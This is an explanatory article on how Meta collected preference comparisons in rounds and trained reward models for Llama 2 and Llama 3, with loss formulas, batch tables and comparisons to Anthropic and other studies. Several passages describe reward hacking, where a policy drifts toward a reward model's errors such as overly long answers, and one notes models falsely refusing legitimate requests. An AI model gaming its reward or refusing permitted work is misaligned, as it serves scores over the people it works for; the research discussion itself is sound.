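# Iterative preference rounds in Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 post-training

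## Why preference data is collected in rounds

Llama 2 and Llama 3 are families of large language models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. Both include chat models, which Meta built through post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. Most of this stage was a repeating cycle. People compared answers from recent versions of the model, and Meta used their judgements to train a second model that scores answers. The scores guided the training of the next version, which produced the next answers to compare. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in fourteen weekly batches and ran the full cycle six times for Llama 3.

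The cycle was repeated because the scoring model is reliable mainly on the kind of answers it was trained on, although running the cycle once would have been simpler and cheaper.

### The parts of one cycle

Post-training starts with a pretrained model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Llama 2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, according to *LLAMA 2*, Meta's paper on the project (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). A pretrained model continues text, so instead of answering a question it may produce another question, as a web page might.

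Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on example prompts paired with good answers, so that it learns to reproduce the answers. Meta stopped collecting these examples for Llama 2 at 27,540. The team checked 180 of them by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often competitive with those written by people, and Meta decided to put more of its annotation effort into comparisons.

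In a preference comparison, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is labeled "chosen". The other is labeled "rejected". According to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online book, the usual reason for collecting comparisons is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert also points out that the chosen response is only better than the rejected one, and both may be wrong.

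Nobody can hire enough annotators to judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. To fit that number to the comparisons, developers usually assume what statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. This gives a loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce, for each comparison:

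loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score, log is the natural logarithm and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts a score gap into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 2 and the rejected one 1. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model puts a 73% probability on the choice the annotator made. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If both responses had the same score, the probability would be 50% and the loss 0.69. If the two scores were swapped, the gap would be −1 and the loss 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons and adjusts the scores most on pairs that the reward model currently ranks in the wrong order.

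The last part is the policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for the model whose behaviour the training changes. Here, the policy is the chat model. In the simplest arrangement, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Across the two projects, Meta used several algorithms to train the policy, including one for Llama 3 that trains it directly on the chosen and rejected pairs.

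### Why one set of comparisons goes stale

Suppose a starting model writes answers of 50 to 150 words, and within this range annotators usually prefer the longer answer because it leaves less out. A reward model can fit those comparisons quite well by scoring length alone. Training then pushes the policy toward longer answers, until it writes 600 words where people would have preferred 200. The reward model still does well on the old pairs, with a loss of perhaps 0.31 on a typical comparison. On pairs of new answers, it scores the worse answer higher, and the same score gap gives a loss of 1.31. Checking the reward model against more of the old comparisons wouldn't reveal this.

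The numbers in that example are invented, but the drift in length is real. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) cites an analysis of AlpacaFarm, a test bed for RLHF methods, in which outputs grew steadily longer after RLHF. Policy training favours whatever scores highest, including answers that score high by mistake, so the policy tends to drift toward the reward model's errors. The score keeps climbing while the answers, as people judge them, stop improving or get worse, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking.

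*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a larger first collection would not, in general, avoid the problem. The paper's argument compares two reward models, one with the lowest possible average loss on pairs of answers from the old policy and one with the lowest possible average loss on pairs from the new policy. On the new pairs, the first model's loss is at least as high as the second's, and the two are typically equal only before the policy has moved. Collecting more comparisons from the old policy brings the trained reward model closer to the first model, but scoring the new policy's answers requires the second.

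The argument assumes that the reward model cannot reproduce human judgement exactly, and this seems a safe assumption. If it could, a single reward model would be the best one on both sets of answers, and training on unlimited data would find it. Real datasets are also finite, so a kind of answer that the old policy almost never wrote contributes almost no comparisons, however flexible the reward model is.

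Developers have some ways to manage without new labels. The usual one is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. This keeps the policy near answers that the reward model can score reliably, but limits how far the policy can improve. Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the old comparisons, counting a pair more heavily if the new policy is more likely than the old one to write those two answers, and then retrain the reward model. This beat standard RLHF in their summarization and chatbot experiments. However, their error guarantee loosens as the largest weight grows, so I expect the correction to be least reliable when the policy has moved furthest.

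The direct remedy is to have people compare answers from the new policy. Ackermann and colleagues set this aside as costly and slow, but Meta chose it. Touvron and colleagues write that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade if not exposed to this new sample distribution", and they conclude that it is important to gather new preference data using the latest Llama 2-Chat models before each new tuning iteration. They support the claim there by citing earlier work, not with an experiment of their own.

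*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an early OpenAI paper, compared offline and online collection of preference data. In the offline version, labelers judged only the original model's outputs. In the online version, they judged the current policy's outputs as training continued, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. On summarization, with 60,000 labels for each version, labelers preferred the online policy's summary for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, the two versions performed about equally well with 5,000 labels each.

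Ziegler and colleagues warn that training runs vary a good deal and are expensive to repeat with human labelers, so the summarization result calls for caution. Their labelers also rewarded copying. The online policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. The 64% result therefore shows that online collection served these labelers' preferences better, but not that it produced better summaries.

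Continuous collection was also difficult to run. A bug in any one part broke the whole training process, and by the time the team identified a careless labeler, it might already have trained the reward model on that person's judgements. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended working in batches, where the team collects comparisons, trains the reward model, freezes it, trains the policy, and then collects the next batch from the new policy. Meta later used a very similar process.

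Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of such a cycle. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human labelers, and the policy had 410 million, which is very small by current standards. Overoptimization tended to fall from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design. Training each reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Pooling also provides more training data, so the freshness of the comparisons can't explain all of that advantage.

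### Anthropic's weekly updates in 2022

The main precedent for Meta's cycle with real annotators and large models came from Anthropic, another AI developer. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold conversations with models of mostly 52 billion parameters. At each turn the workers saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate red-teaming task they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful response. The data came in three portions, from progressively better models:

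| Portion | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An initial model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several samples, usually 16, as a reward model scored them | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF policies that Anthropic updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

Anthropic made the weekly updates because of a version of the staleness problem. In one experiment, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and checked its answers with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit it. Bai and colleagues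 attributed this to a shortage of comparisons between very good answers, because the early models rarely wrote such answers.

To address this, they trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its answers, since a policy trained for high scores should produce answers at the top of the score range. They mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models and policies on the mixture, then repeated the process. They worried that RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, which would narrow the data over time. Deploying several snapshots of the policy at once partly addressed this.

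Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained only on the first two portions. But the online model also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test. One policy used the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three portions. The total number of comparisons and the training settings were the same. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy that used all three portions.

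This is much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, and it strongly supports the claim that data from improved models is more useful than the same amount of data from the initial one. It is weaker evidence for the weekly updates in particular. A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which involved no updated policy, and no run left out only the online third. Each run also drew prompts from its own comparisons, so the prompts differed too. The crowdworkers also changed over the project. Bai and colleagues say that the workers' quality probably improved, so the later comparisons may simply have been better labelled.

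The updates also did not make the reward model fully trustworthy. The final version predicted the crowdworkers' choice 74% of the time on base comparisons, 70% on rejection-sampling comparisons and 67% on online comparisons, which fits the idea that good answers are harder to tell apart. It also overestimated how much crowdworkers would like the online policies, although much of that gap came from differences between the training prompts and the test conversations. The online portion contained no red-teaming data, so it provides little evidence on whether weekly updates help with safety.

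### What Meta has made public

Most of the record on Meta's rounds comes from two papers, the Llama 2 paper and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The first reports 1,418,091 comparisons that Meta collected itself. The second describes six rounds "following Llama 2", with new preference annotations in each. It breaks the comparisons down by type (82% are general English) but doesn't give a total.

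Meta released the trained models but not the preference comparisons it collected for them. Anthropic published its helpfulness comparisons, and Meta used 122,387 of them alongside its own data for Llama 2. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He also calls the need for comparisons from the current model "not well documented", and cites the repeated training stages in reports such as Llama 2's as evidence for that need. Without Meta's comparisons, an outside researcher can't train a reward model on only the early batches and measure how inaccurately it scores a later policy's responses.

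## Llama 2, 2023: fourteen weekly batches of comparisons

Touvron and colleagues recall that many people on the Llama 2 team initially preferred to spend the annotation effort on written answers. They saw these as a denser training signal, and reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability. A 200-token answer gives the model 200 predictions to learn from, while a choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information. Meta still ended up with about 1.4 million of these choices and fewer than 28,000 written answers.

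### From written answers to comparisons

Meta started supervised fine-tuning with public instruction datasets. Many third-party examples lacked enough variety and quality for a dialogue model, so Meta set millions of them aside and had its vendors' annotators write new ones. Training on this much smaller set notably improved results. Content managers reviewed the annotations, corrected small faults and rejected answers that needed major changes. Even so, data from different vendors and annotation platforms could produce markedly different models.

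The team found that tens of thousands of good answers were enough, and stopped at 27,540. After checking 180 examples, it shifted its effort toward comparisons. Touvron and colleagues don't report how often the model's answers matched the human-written ones, whether the reviewers knew which were which, or whether the model had already trained on those prompts, which would have given it an advantage. The check is weak evidence of how well the model wrote in general, but it was a reasonable basis for moving the budget, because if a model already writes about as well as its annotators, more answers of similar quality probably won't teach it much.

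Touvron and colleagues also argue more broadly that comparisons can go on improving a model after written examples have stopped helping. Even skilled annotators vary a good deal in how they write, and a model that learns to reproduce their answers learns the poor ones too. It also can't be expected to write better than the best annotators. People are arguably more consistent when they compare two answers, so a reward model soon learns to give the poor ones low scores. People can also recognise a better answer than they could have written.

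This is plausible, but Meta did not report an experiment that spent the same budget on more written answers. People also disagreed quite often in their judgements. In Meta's later evaluations, three raters compared the helpfulness of two responses on a seven-point scale. Their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement, and was lower when the two models were about equally good.

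For safety, the team switched entirely to RLHF sooner, after only a few thousand written examples, because by then the model's safe responses were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

### One comparison, step by step

Candidates for annotation work had to pass four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second covered sensitive topics and ranking answers, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of its 42 questions. In the third, they graded and ranked answers that members of Meta's team had already judged, and had to agree with the team on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the last, they had to write at least six responses. This selection probably made the labels more consistent, but it also means that the preference data came from people Meta had chosen partly because they shared its preferences.

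An annotator wrote a prompt, and two variants of the model each produced a response. Meta also varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At a low temperature, a model almost always picks the most likely token, so two responses from the same model may be nearly identical and leave nothing to compare. Using a second model and higher temperatures makes the responses more varied. When Meta had a new version of the policy, it sampled responses from both the new version and the previous one, so the annotators' choices also showed whether the new version was worse on new prompts, without extra annotation.

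Next, the annotator had to pick one of the two responses, with no option to declare a tie, and rate it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure" than the other. This gave eight possible verdicts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes an eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work and notes that an even number of points rules out ties. Meta's lowest level is close to a tie, but the record still labels one response chosen and the other rejected.

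Meta preferred this two-way choice to other schemes mainly because it allowed the greatest diversity of prompts. Ranking four responses to one prompt produces six pairs that all share that prompt, while six separate comparisons can cover six different prompts.

Most comparisons took place within a conversation, with an average of 3.9 turns. According to Lambert, when annotators judge every turn, the conversation traditionally continues from the chosen response. This is practical only if the same person writes the prompts and judges the responses, because the next message has to follow at once. Lambert says it is an open question whether different people should do these two jobs, since someone who has just expressed an opinion may favour the response that agrees with it. Meta's annotators did both, and Touvron and colleagues don't report testing for this bias.

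Annotators judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, each with its own guidelines. A detailed answer to a dangerous request can be unsafe even though it gives the user what they asked for, so annotators told only to choose the better response would have had to decide for themselves whether helpfulness or safety mattered more.

### What the batches contained

Touvron and colleagues give the following figures for the fourteen batches. I added the running total. An example consists of the prompt, any earlier conversation and a response.

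| Batch | Comparisons | Running total | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per example | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547 | 159 |
| 2 | 17,072 | 22,633 | 4.0 | 555 | 171 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 52,779 | 3.9 | 603 | 196 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 3.9 | 653 | 183 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 138,360 | 3.7 | 604 | 163 |
| 6 | 57,746 | 196,106 | 4.1 | 655 | 198 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 3.9 | 662 | 210 |
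| 8 | 95,235 | 375,729 | 3.6 | 670 | 212 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 502,964 | 3.6 | 675 | 215 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 3.7 | 724 | 230 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 776,561 | 3.8 | 812 | 251 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 957,854 | 3.9 | 817 | 251 |
| 13 | 210,881 | 1,168,735 | 4.2 | 906 | 256 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 4.3 | 1,008 | 259 |

The last batch was about 45 times the size of the first. The first seven batches contain 20% of the comparisons, and the last three contain 45%. Meta attributes the growth to more annotators joining over time and to annotators working faster as they became familiar with the tasks.

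Data vendors also usually deliver weekly. Lambert describes a typical contract of about six weeks, with the first weeks spent refining the instructions together. The customer can expect to discard more of the early data than the later data, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. His example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000. Llama 2's small opening batches fit this pattern, on a much larger scale. Meta gave no price, but Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in Lambert's newsletter, estimates that the preference data cost about $8 million. This corrected an earlier figure of about $20 million, which was calculated without accounting for the roughly four turns per prompt. The lower figure is still an outsider's guess, and works out at roughly $5.60 per comparison.

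Meta trained five RLHF versions during the project, so it can't have had a new policy for each of the fourteen batches. The published figures show how quickly the data accumulated, but they don't identify which versions generated the responses in each batch or show how fresh each comparison was when Meta used it.

The examples also became longer, from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to an effort to make the data more complex by collecting more multi-turn conversations. The table supports this only in part. Between batches 1 and 9, the average number of turns fell from 4.4 to 3.6, while the average example grew by 128 tokens. The average number of turns then rose to 4.3 in batch 14, still slightly below batch 1. Responses became 63% longer over the whole project.

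Longer responses may reflect more demanding prompts or the drift in length described earlier, and averages alone can't separate the two explanations. To guard against such drift, the Meta team that later refined Llama 3.1 for chats with AI characters filtered response pairs by their difference in length, so that the preference model would not rely on length (Nie, Guan and colleagues, *CharacterFlywheel*, 2026). The Llama 2 paper describes no such filter.

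The later batches contained far more comparisons, so any gain from them could come from the data being fresher or from there being more of it. Anthropic's controlled test held the number of comparisons fixed to separate these effects, but Meta's weekly figures have no such control.

### Harder prompts for helpfulness

Meta also changed what it asked annotators to write. Their helpfulness prompts were relatively simple with the first model, and later became more complex and covered skills the model had not yet learned. Touvron and colleagues call this a curriculum and developed it with the annotation platforms.

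The Llama 2 paper doesn't explain why the prompts became more complex over time, but this order makes sense for comparisons. If a weak model gets a very complex request, both responses may be bad, and the annotator's choice between them reveals little about what a good one looks like. Both responses may be good if a strong model gets an easy request. The most useful prompts lie between these extremes and become harder as the model improves.

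To illustrate the curriculum, Meta sampled answers to the prompts from each batch, scored them with a reward model, and plotted the median and maximum scores by batch. Both fell as the batches went on. A lower median alone might mean that the models had become more erratic, but the lower maximum means that even their best answers scored worse. Since the models were improving over the same period, Touvron and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the later prompts were harder on average.

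Scores are hard to compare this way because the reward model's loss depends only on score gaps. Adding 3 points to the score of every response to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so training doesn't directly determine whether a score of 2 means the same thing on different prompts. A batch could score lower because its conversations are longer or its topics less familiar, even if the answers are just as good.

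Meta has some evidence that scores can be compared across prompts. On a separate test set, the reward models tended to give higher scores to answers that people rated higher for quality. The falling curves therefore reasonably support the claim that prompts became harder, though they don't measure by how much. Meta continued to use the idea in the AI-character project, where Nie and colleagues measured prompt difficulty by reward score to keep a suitable range of difficulty in the training data.

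The curriculum also makes the batches harder to compare. If annotators found it harder to choose between responses in batch 14 than in batch 2, the cause could be a better policy, harder prompts or both.

### Adversarial prompts for safety

For safety, annotators wrote prompts they believed could lead the model to respond unsafely. Meta's instructions combined a risk category with a style of question. The categories fell into three broad groups: criminal activities, hateful or otherwise harmful activities, and advice that calls for a qualified professional, such as a doctor or lawyer. The styles included psychological pressure, false premises, role play, unusual wording and languages other than English.

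Combining topics and styles in a grid made it easier to cover the subject systematically, because Meta could ask annotators for the missing combinations. Without the grid, annotators might return to a few obvious topics or to one trick that had already worked. A model could then learn to refuse a direct question on some topic but answer the same question inside a story.

The annotators then chose the safest response using Meta's guidelines, whereas annotators in Anthropic's red-teaming task chose the more harmful one. Under Meta's guidelines, a good response first dealt with any immediate danger, then explained the risks, and gave further information if possible. The team revised the guidelines as it identified new risks.

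Annotators also recorded whether each response was safe, which divided the safety comparisons into three groups:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Share of safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 18% |
| Safe | Safe | 47% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 35% |

Only 18% of the comparisons contrast a safe response with an unsafe one. In the other 82%, the two responses were both safe or both unsafe, and the annotator may have preferred one because it explained the risks better or gave less harmful detail. Overall, 44% of the individual responses were unsafe, but this doesn't measure how the models behaved in ordinary use, because the annotators were trying to provoke them.

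Meta left out every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because Touvron and colleagues believed that people would also prefer the safer response. The rule removes simple mistakes, but it would also remove reasoned choices. An annotator could, for example, have preferred a helpful answer with a minor safety fault to a useless refusal. Without such pairs, a reward model has fewer chances to learn that a response can be too cautious. Meta later found that false refusals, in which the model declines a legitimate request that looks unsafe, became more common as it trained on more safety data. It didn't test whether the missing pairs contributed, and it doesn't report how many there were.

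The table of batches combines safety and helpfulness comparisons, so it doesn't show how many there were of each. In one experiment on the effect of safety data, Meta used about 0.9 million helpfulness samples and at most 0.1 million safety samples, which suggests that safety made up a small part of the total.

### Closer choices as the models improved

Annotators became less sure of their preferences over the fourteen batches. Touvron and colleagues report that the share of "negligibly better / unsure" ratings rose dramatically, while the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. They attribute this to the models improving, which made it hard to choose between two very good responses.

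Other changes probably contributed. Bai and colleagues worried that RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, and two similar answers are hard to rank whether or not they are good. The responses also became longer, and new annotators kept joining. The trend fits Meta's explanation, but it isn't an independent measure of how much the models improved.

For the reward model, a close choice provides a noisier label. Suppose that 90% of annotators would pick the same response in a clear pair, and that only 55% would agree in a near tie. If p is the share who agree and either response was equally likely to be the favourite beforehand, one annotator's choice provides this many bits of information about which response the majority prefers:

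information = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result is 0.53 bits for the clear pair, more than seventy times the 0.007 bits for the near tie. These percentages are invented, but Meta did find that annotators agreed more often on distinct responses than on similar ones. Its final reward models predicted the annotators' choices only about 55% of the time on the closest pairs in their own domains, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A batch with 45 times as many comparisons therefore doesn't provide 45 times as much information about which responses people prefer.

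Near ties can still be useful, because a reward model also has to learn when two responses deserve almost the same score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one label adds precision to the estimated score gap in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. This is 0.25 for an exact tie and 0.09 for a pair on which 90% agree, so the close pair is more informative by this measure. However, annotators still have to pick a winner, so training on each label pushes the two scores apart. These effects cancel out only over many similar pairs in which annotators favour each kind of response about equally often.

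A label's usefulness also depends on which responses were compared. Meta's later batches presumably included more comparisons between very good answers, which Bai and colleagues had found too scarce. A clear choice between two early responses is easier to learn from, but it may concern mistakes the current policy no longer makes.

Meta kept the near ties when it trained the Llama 2 reward models. For Llama 3, it discarded pairs with similar responses, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, but it had already paid people to compare them. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) studies how to choose the pairs before anyone labels them, because extra responses are cheap to generate and human judgements are expensive. A developer could sample several responses to each prompt and send annotators only the pair that seems most worth comparing. The Llama 2 paper describes no such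 selection, so annotators apparently judged whichever two responses the models produced.

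## Llama 2: retraining the reward models as data arrived

Meta used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. As weekly batches of comparisons came in, it retrained them on the growing pool.

### Separate models for helpfulness and safety

Touvron and colleagues illustrate the conflict between helpfulness and safety with a response that explains how the people behind a Ponzi scheme set it up. On a scale from 0 to 1, the helpfulness model gave it 0.98 and the safety model gave it 0.21. Another response, refusing to help someone sell customers cars that don't run, scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness.

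A single reward model would have to account for such conflicts in one score. It would also have to distinguish adversarial prompts from ordinary ones, because refusing is the better response only to some prompts. Touvron and colleagues thought these competing demands might interfere with training, so they trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

They don't report how a single model with all the data would have done. The closest evidence is how well each model did on the other's test pairs. Accuracy here is the percentage of held-out pairs in which the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one:

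| Reward model | Test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
| Safety | Safety | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |

The safety model does badly on helpfulness pairs. The helpfulness model comes within 1.7 points of the safety model on safety pairs, probably partly because its training data included some safety comparisons. But it gets 10.1% of the clearest safety pairs wrong, compared with 5.7% for the safety model, and mistakes on those pairs are likely to do the most damage. This favours keeping a separate safety model, although one model trained on the full pool might have done as well as the two together.

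### Starting from a chat model

Meta built each reward model from a saved version of the chat model. It replaced the final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number, and left the rest of the architecture unchanged.

Touvron and colleagues wanted the reward model to have the same information as the policy. Suppose the policy can produce the correct opening year of a bridge, but the reward model comes from a weaker network that never learned it. The reward model then has no basis for scoring the correct year above a wrong one, and may give a higher score to whichever answer sounds more confident. Training against those scores could teach the policy to make things up. Starting both models from the same network removes this mismatch, but presumably leaves them with the same gaps. If neither has learned the correct year, only the annotators' choices can correct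 the error.

The Llama 2 paper doesn't specify which version of the chat model each retraining started from, or whether a new reward model continued from the previous one. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, every round's reward model started from the same base model. Meta made a single pass over the data because longer training had led to overfitting in earlier experiments. Each training step used 512 pairs, so the first weekly batch would have filled fewer than eleven steps.

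### Keeping the open datasets

Meta made up for the small early batches with about 1.5 million comparisons from public preference data. More than a million came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the rest included Anthropic's dialogues and OpenAI's summaries.

By the fourteenth batch, Meta had collected nearly as many comparisons as the public datasets contained and could have dropped the public ones. None of the public responses came from Llama 2-Chat, and Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model's role was to learn people's preferences among Llama 2-Chat's outputs specifically. They kept the public data because they saw no harm from it in their experiments and thought it could help the reward model generalise and prevent reward hacking.

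The Llama 2 paper gives no figures for this, but it is plausible. If the policy drifts toward new kinds of answers, a broad dataset is more likely to contain similar ones. A large reward model may also be able to fit both the old and new comparisons, in which case keeping the old data needn't worsen its fit to the new.

After extensive experiments, Meta settled on a different data mixture for each model. The safety model's data was 90% Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and 10% helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness comparisons especially helped on pairs in which both responses were safe, which makes sense because an annotator choosing between two safe responses may well pick the more useful one. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus "equal parts" of data sampled from the safety comparisons and the public datasets. It is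 unclear whether "equal parts" means that those two sources were equal to each other or that the whole sample matched the helpfulness data in size.

The mixture of sources in Meta's preference data would have complicated any attempt to correct for stale data without new labels. The reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues requires the probability that the original policy assigned to every response in the training data, but Meta's responses came from many Llama 2 variants, other developers' models and people on public forums.

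### A margin for stronger preferences

The standard pairwise loss treats every choice alike, whether the annotator found one response significantly better or was unsure. Meta used the rating by subtracting a margin, m, from the score gap:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m )

It tried a small and a large set of margins. The last column below gives the loss under the large set when the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher:

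| Annotator's rating | Small margin | Large margin | Loss at a gap of 1, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 1.31 |
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 2.13 |

The reward model ranks the pair correctly in every row, and without a margin the loss would be 0.31 each time. With a margin of 3, the loss falls to 0.31 only when the gap between the two scores reaches 4. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart when the annotator saw a large difference between the responses.

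Touvron and colleagues tested both sets on the helpfulness model:

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The large margin raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and lowered it by 0.2 on the closest. The average gain was half a point or less, which could be partly noise. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch, so the helpfulness test set had at most 14,000 pairs. An accuracy near 63% on that many pairs has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Estimates of the differences between models are more precise than that because the models were tested on the same pairs, but Touvron and colleagues don't report repeated training runs.

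The margin also split the reward scores into a high group and a low group, and the large margin separated them more. Touvron and colleagues point out that this could matter for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Meta later used to train the policy, because PPO can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution.

Researchers at Nvidia later ran a direct comparison. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained reward models on 6,766 comparisons with the standard loss, Meta's margin loss and a "scaled" loss, which multiplies the standard loss by the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3). They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 comparisons:

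| Starting model | Standard | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| The same model after training to predict helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The margin again made little difference overall. In the first row, the averages are equal, but safety rose by 4.1 points and reasoning fell by 3.1.

Wang and colleagues object to the margin loss on pairs like the one worked through above. With a gap of 1 and the strongest preference, the model has ranked the pair correctly, but the margin loss is 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the scaled loss. They argue that such a high margin loss could move the model away from predictions it already gets right. But the margin loss widens this pair's gap in the correct direction, so any harm would have to come from its effect on other pairs.

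Their test also has limits. For each run, they reported the best RewardBench score among several saved versions, which can exaggerate small differences. They removed pairs without a clear overall preference, and their training set was about 210 times smaller than Meta's collection. The results are still fairly good evidence that preference strength is useful information and that a margin isn't the best way to use it.

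Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, make the more basic criticism that developers choose the margins by hand, without any model of how people use the rating scale. Their alternative treats each rating as a range of gaps between the two responses' scores and learns the boundaries between the ranges from the data. A wider gap always lowers Meta's loss, even when the annotator called the chosen response only slightly better, whereas their loss rises if the gap is too wide for that rating. They report results that match or beat the hand-set methods, and their models predict the rating to within one level about 85% of the time.

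### A threshold for unsafe responses

Meta also added a term to the safety model's loss that taught it to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. Touvron and colleagues call it an auxiliary safety loss and don't give its formula. They report these results on the safety test set:

| Measure | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, safe response chosen over unsafe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
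| Accuracy, both responses safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Accuracy, both responses unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Recall: unsafe responses that score below 0.5 | 73.0% | 90.4% |

Accuracy barely changed, but recall rose by more than 17 points. The two measures can move separately because the pairwise loss depends only on score gaps. A reward model that gives a safe response 0.9 and an unsafe one 0.6 has ranked the pair correctly, but a cutoff of 0.5 would still classify the unsafe response as safe. The extra term ties the scores to a fixed scale, which Meta needed because it used a cutoff when training the policy.

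Recall doesn't measure false alarms, so a model that scored every response below 0.5 would reach 100% recall. Touvron and colleagues don't report false alarms at 0.5. For policy training, Meta used a lower cutoff of 0.15, which flags fewer responses. On the safety test set, 89% of the responses this cutoff flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe responses.

### What 63% accuracy means

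Meta's reward model was only 63.2% accurate on helpfulness pairs, where guessing would be right half the time, but it did better than the alternatives Meta tried. GPT-4, prompted to choose the better answer, reached 58.6%, and two public reward models reached 53.8% and 52.8%. Meta's model had the advantage of training on the same annotators' choices. It scored between 71% and 80% on four public test sets, so Meta's own pairs were apparently harder.

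The average was low partly because many pairs were close. If the four ratings had been equally common, the helpfulness model's average would have been 66.0%. People also disagree about close pairs. Wang and colleagues collected three to five independent judgements on most of their pairs, and the ratings averaged out to no preference on 22% of them. If people split 55 to 45 on a pair, even an ideal reward model will match a randomly chosen annotator only 55% of the time. Such errors matter little, since the two answers are about equally good.

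The safety average has a similar explanation. Most safety comparisons were between two safe or two unsafe responses, and the model's accuracy on those pairs was below 60%, compared with 94.3% when only one response was safe. Weighting the three accuracy figures by how common each kind of pair was gives 64.7%, almost exactly the reported average.

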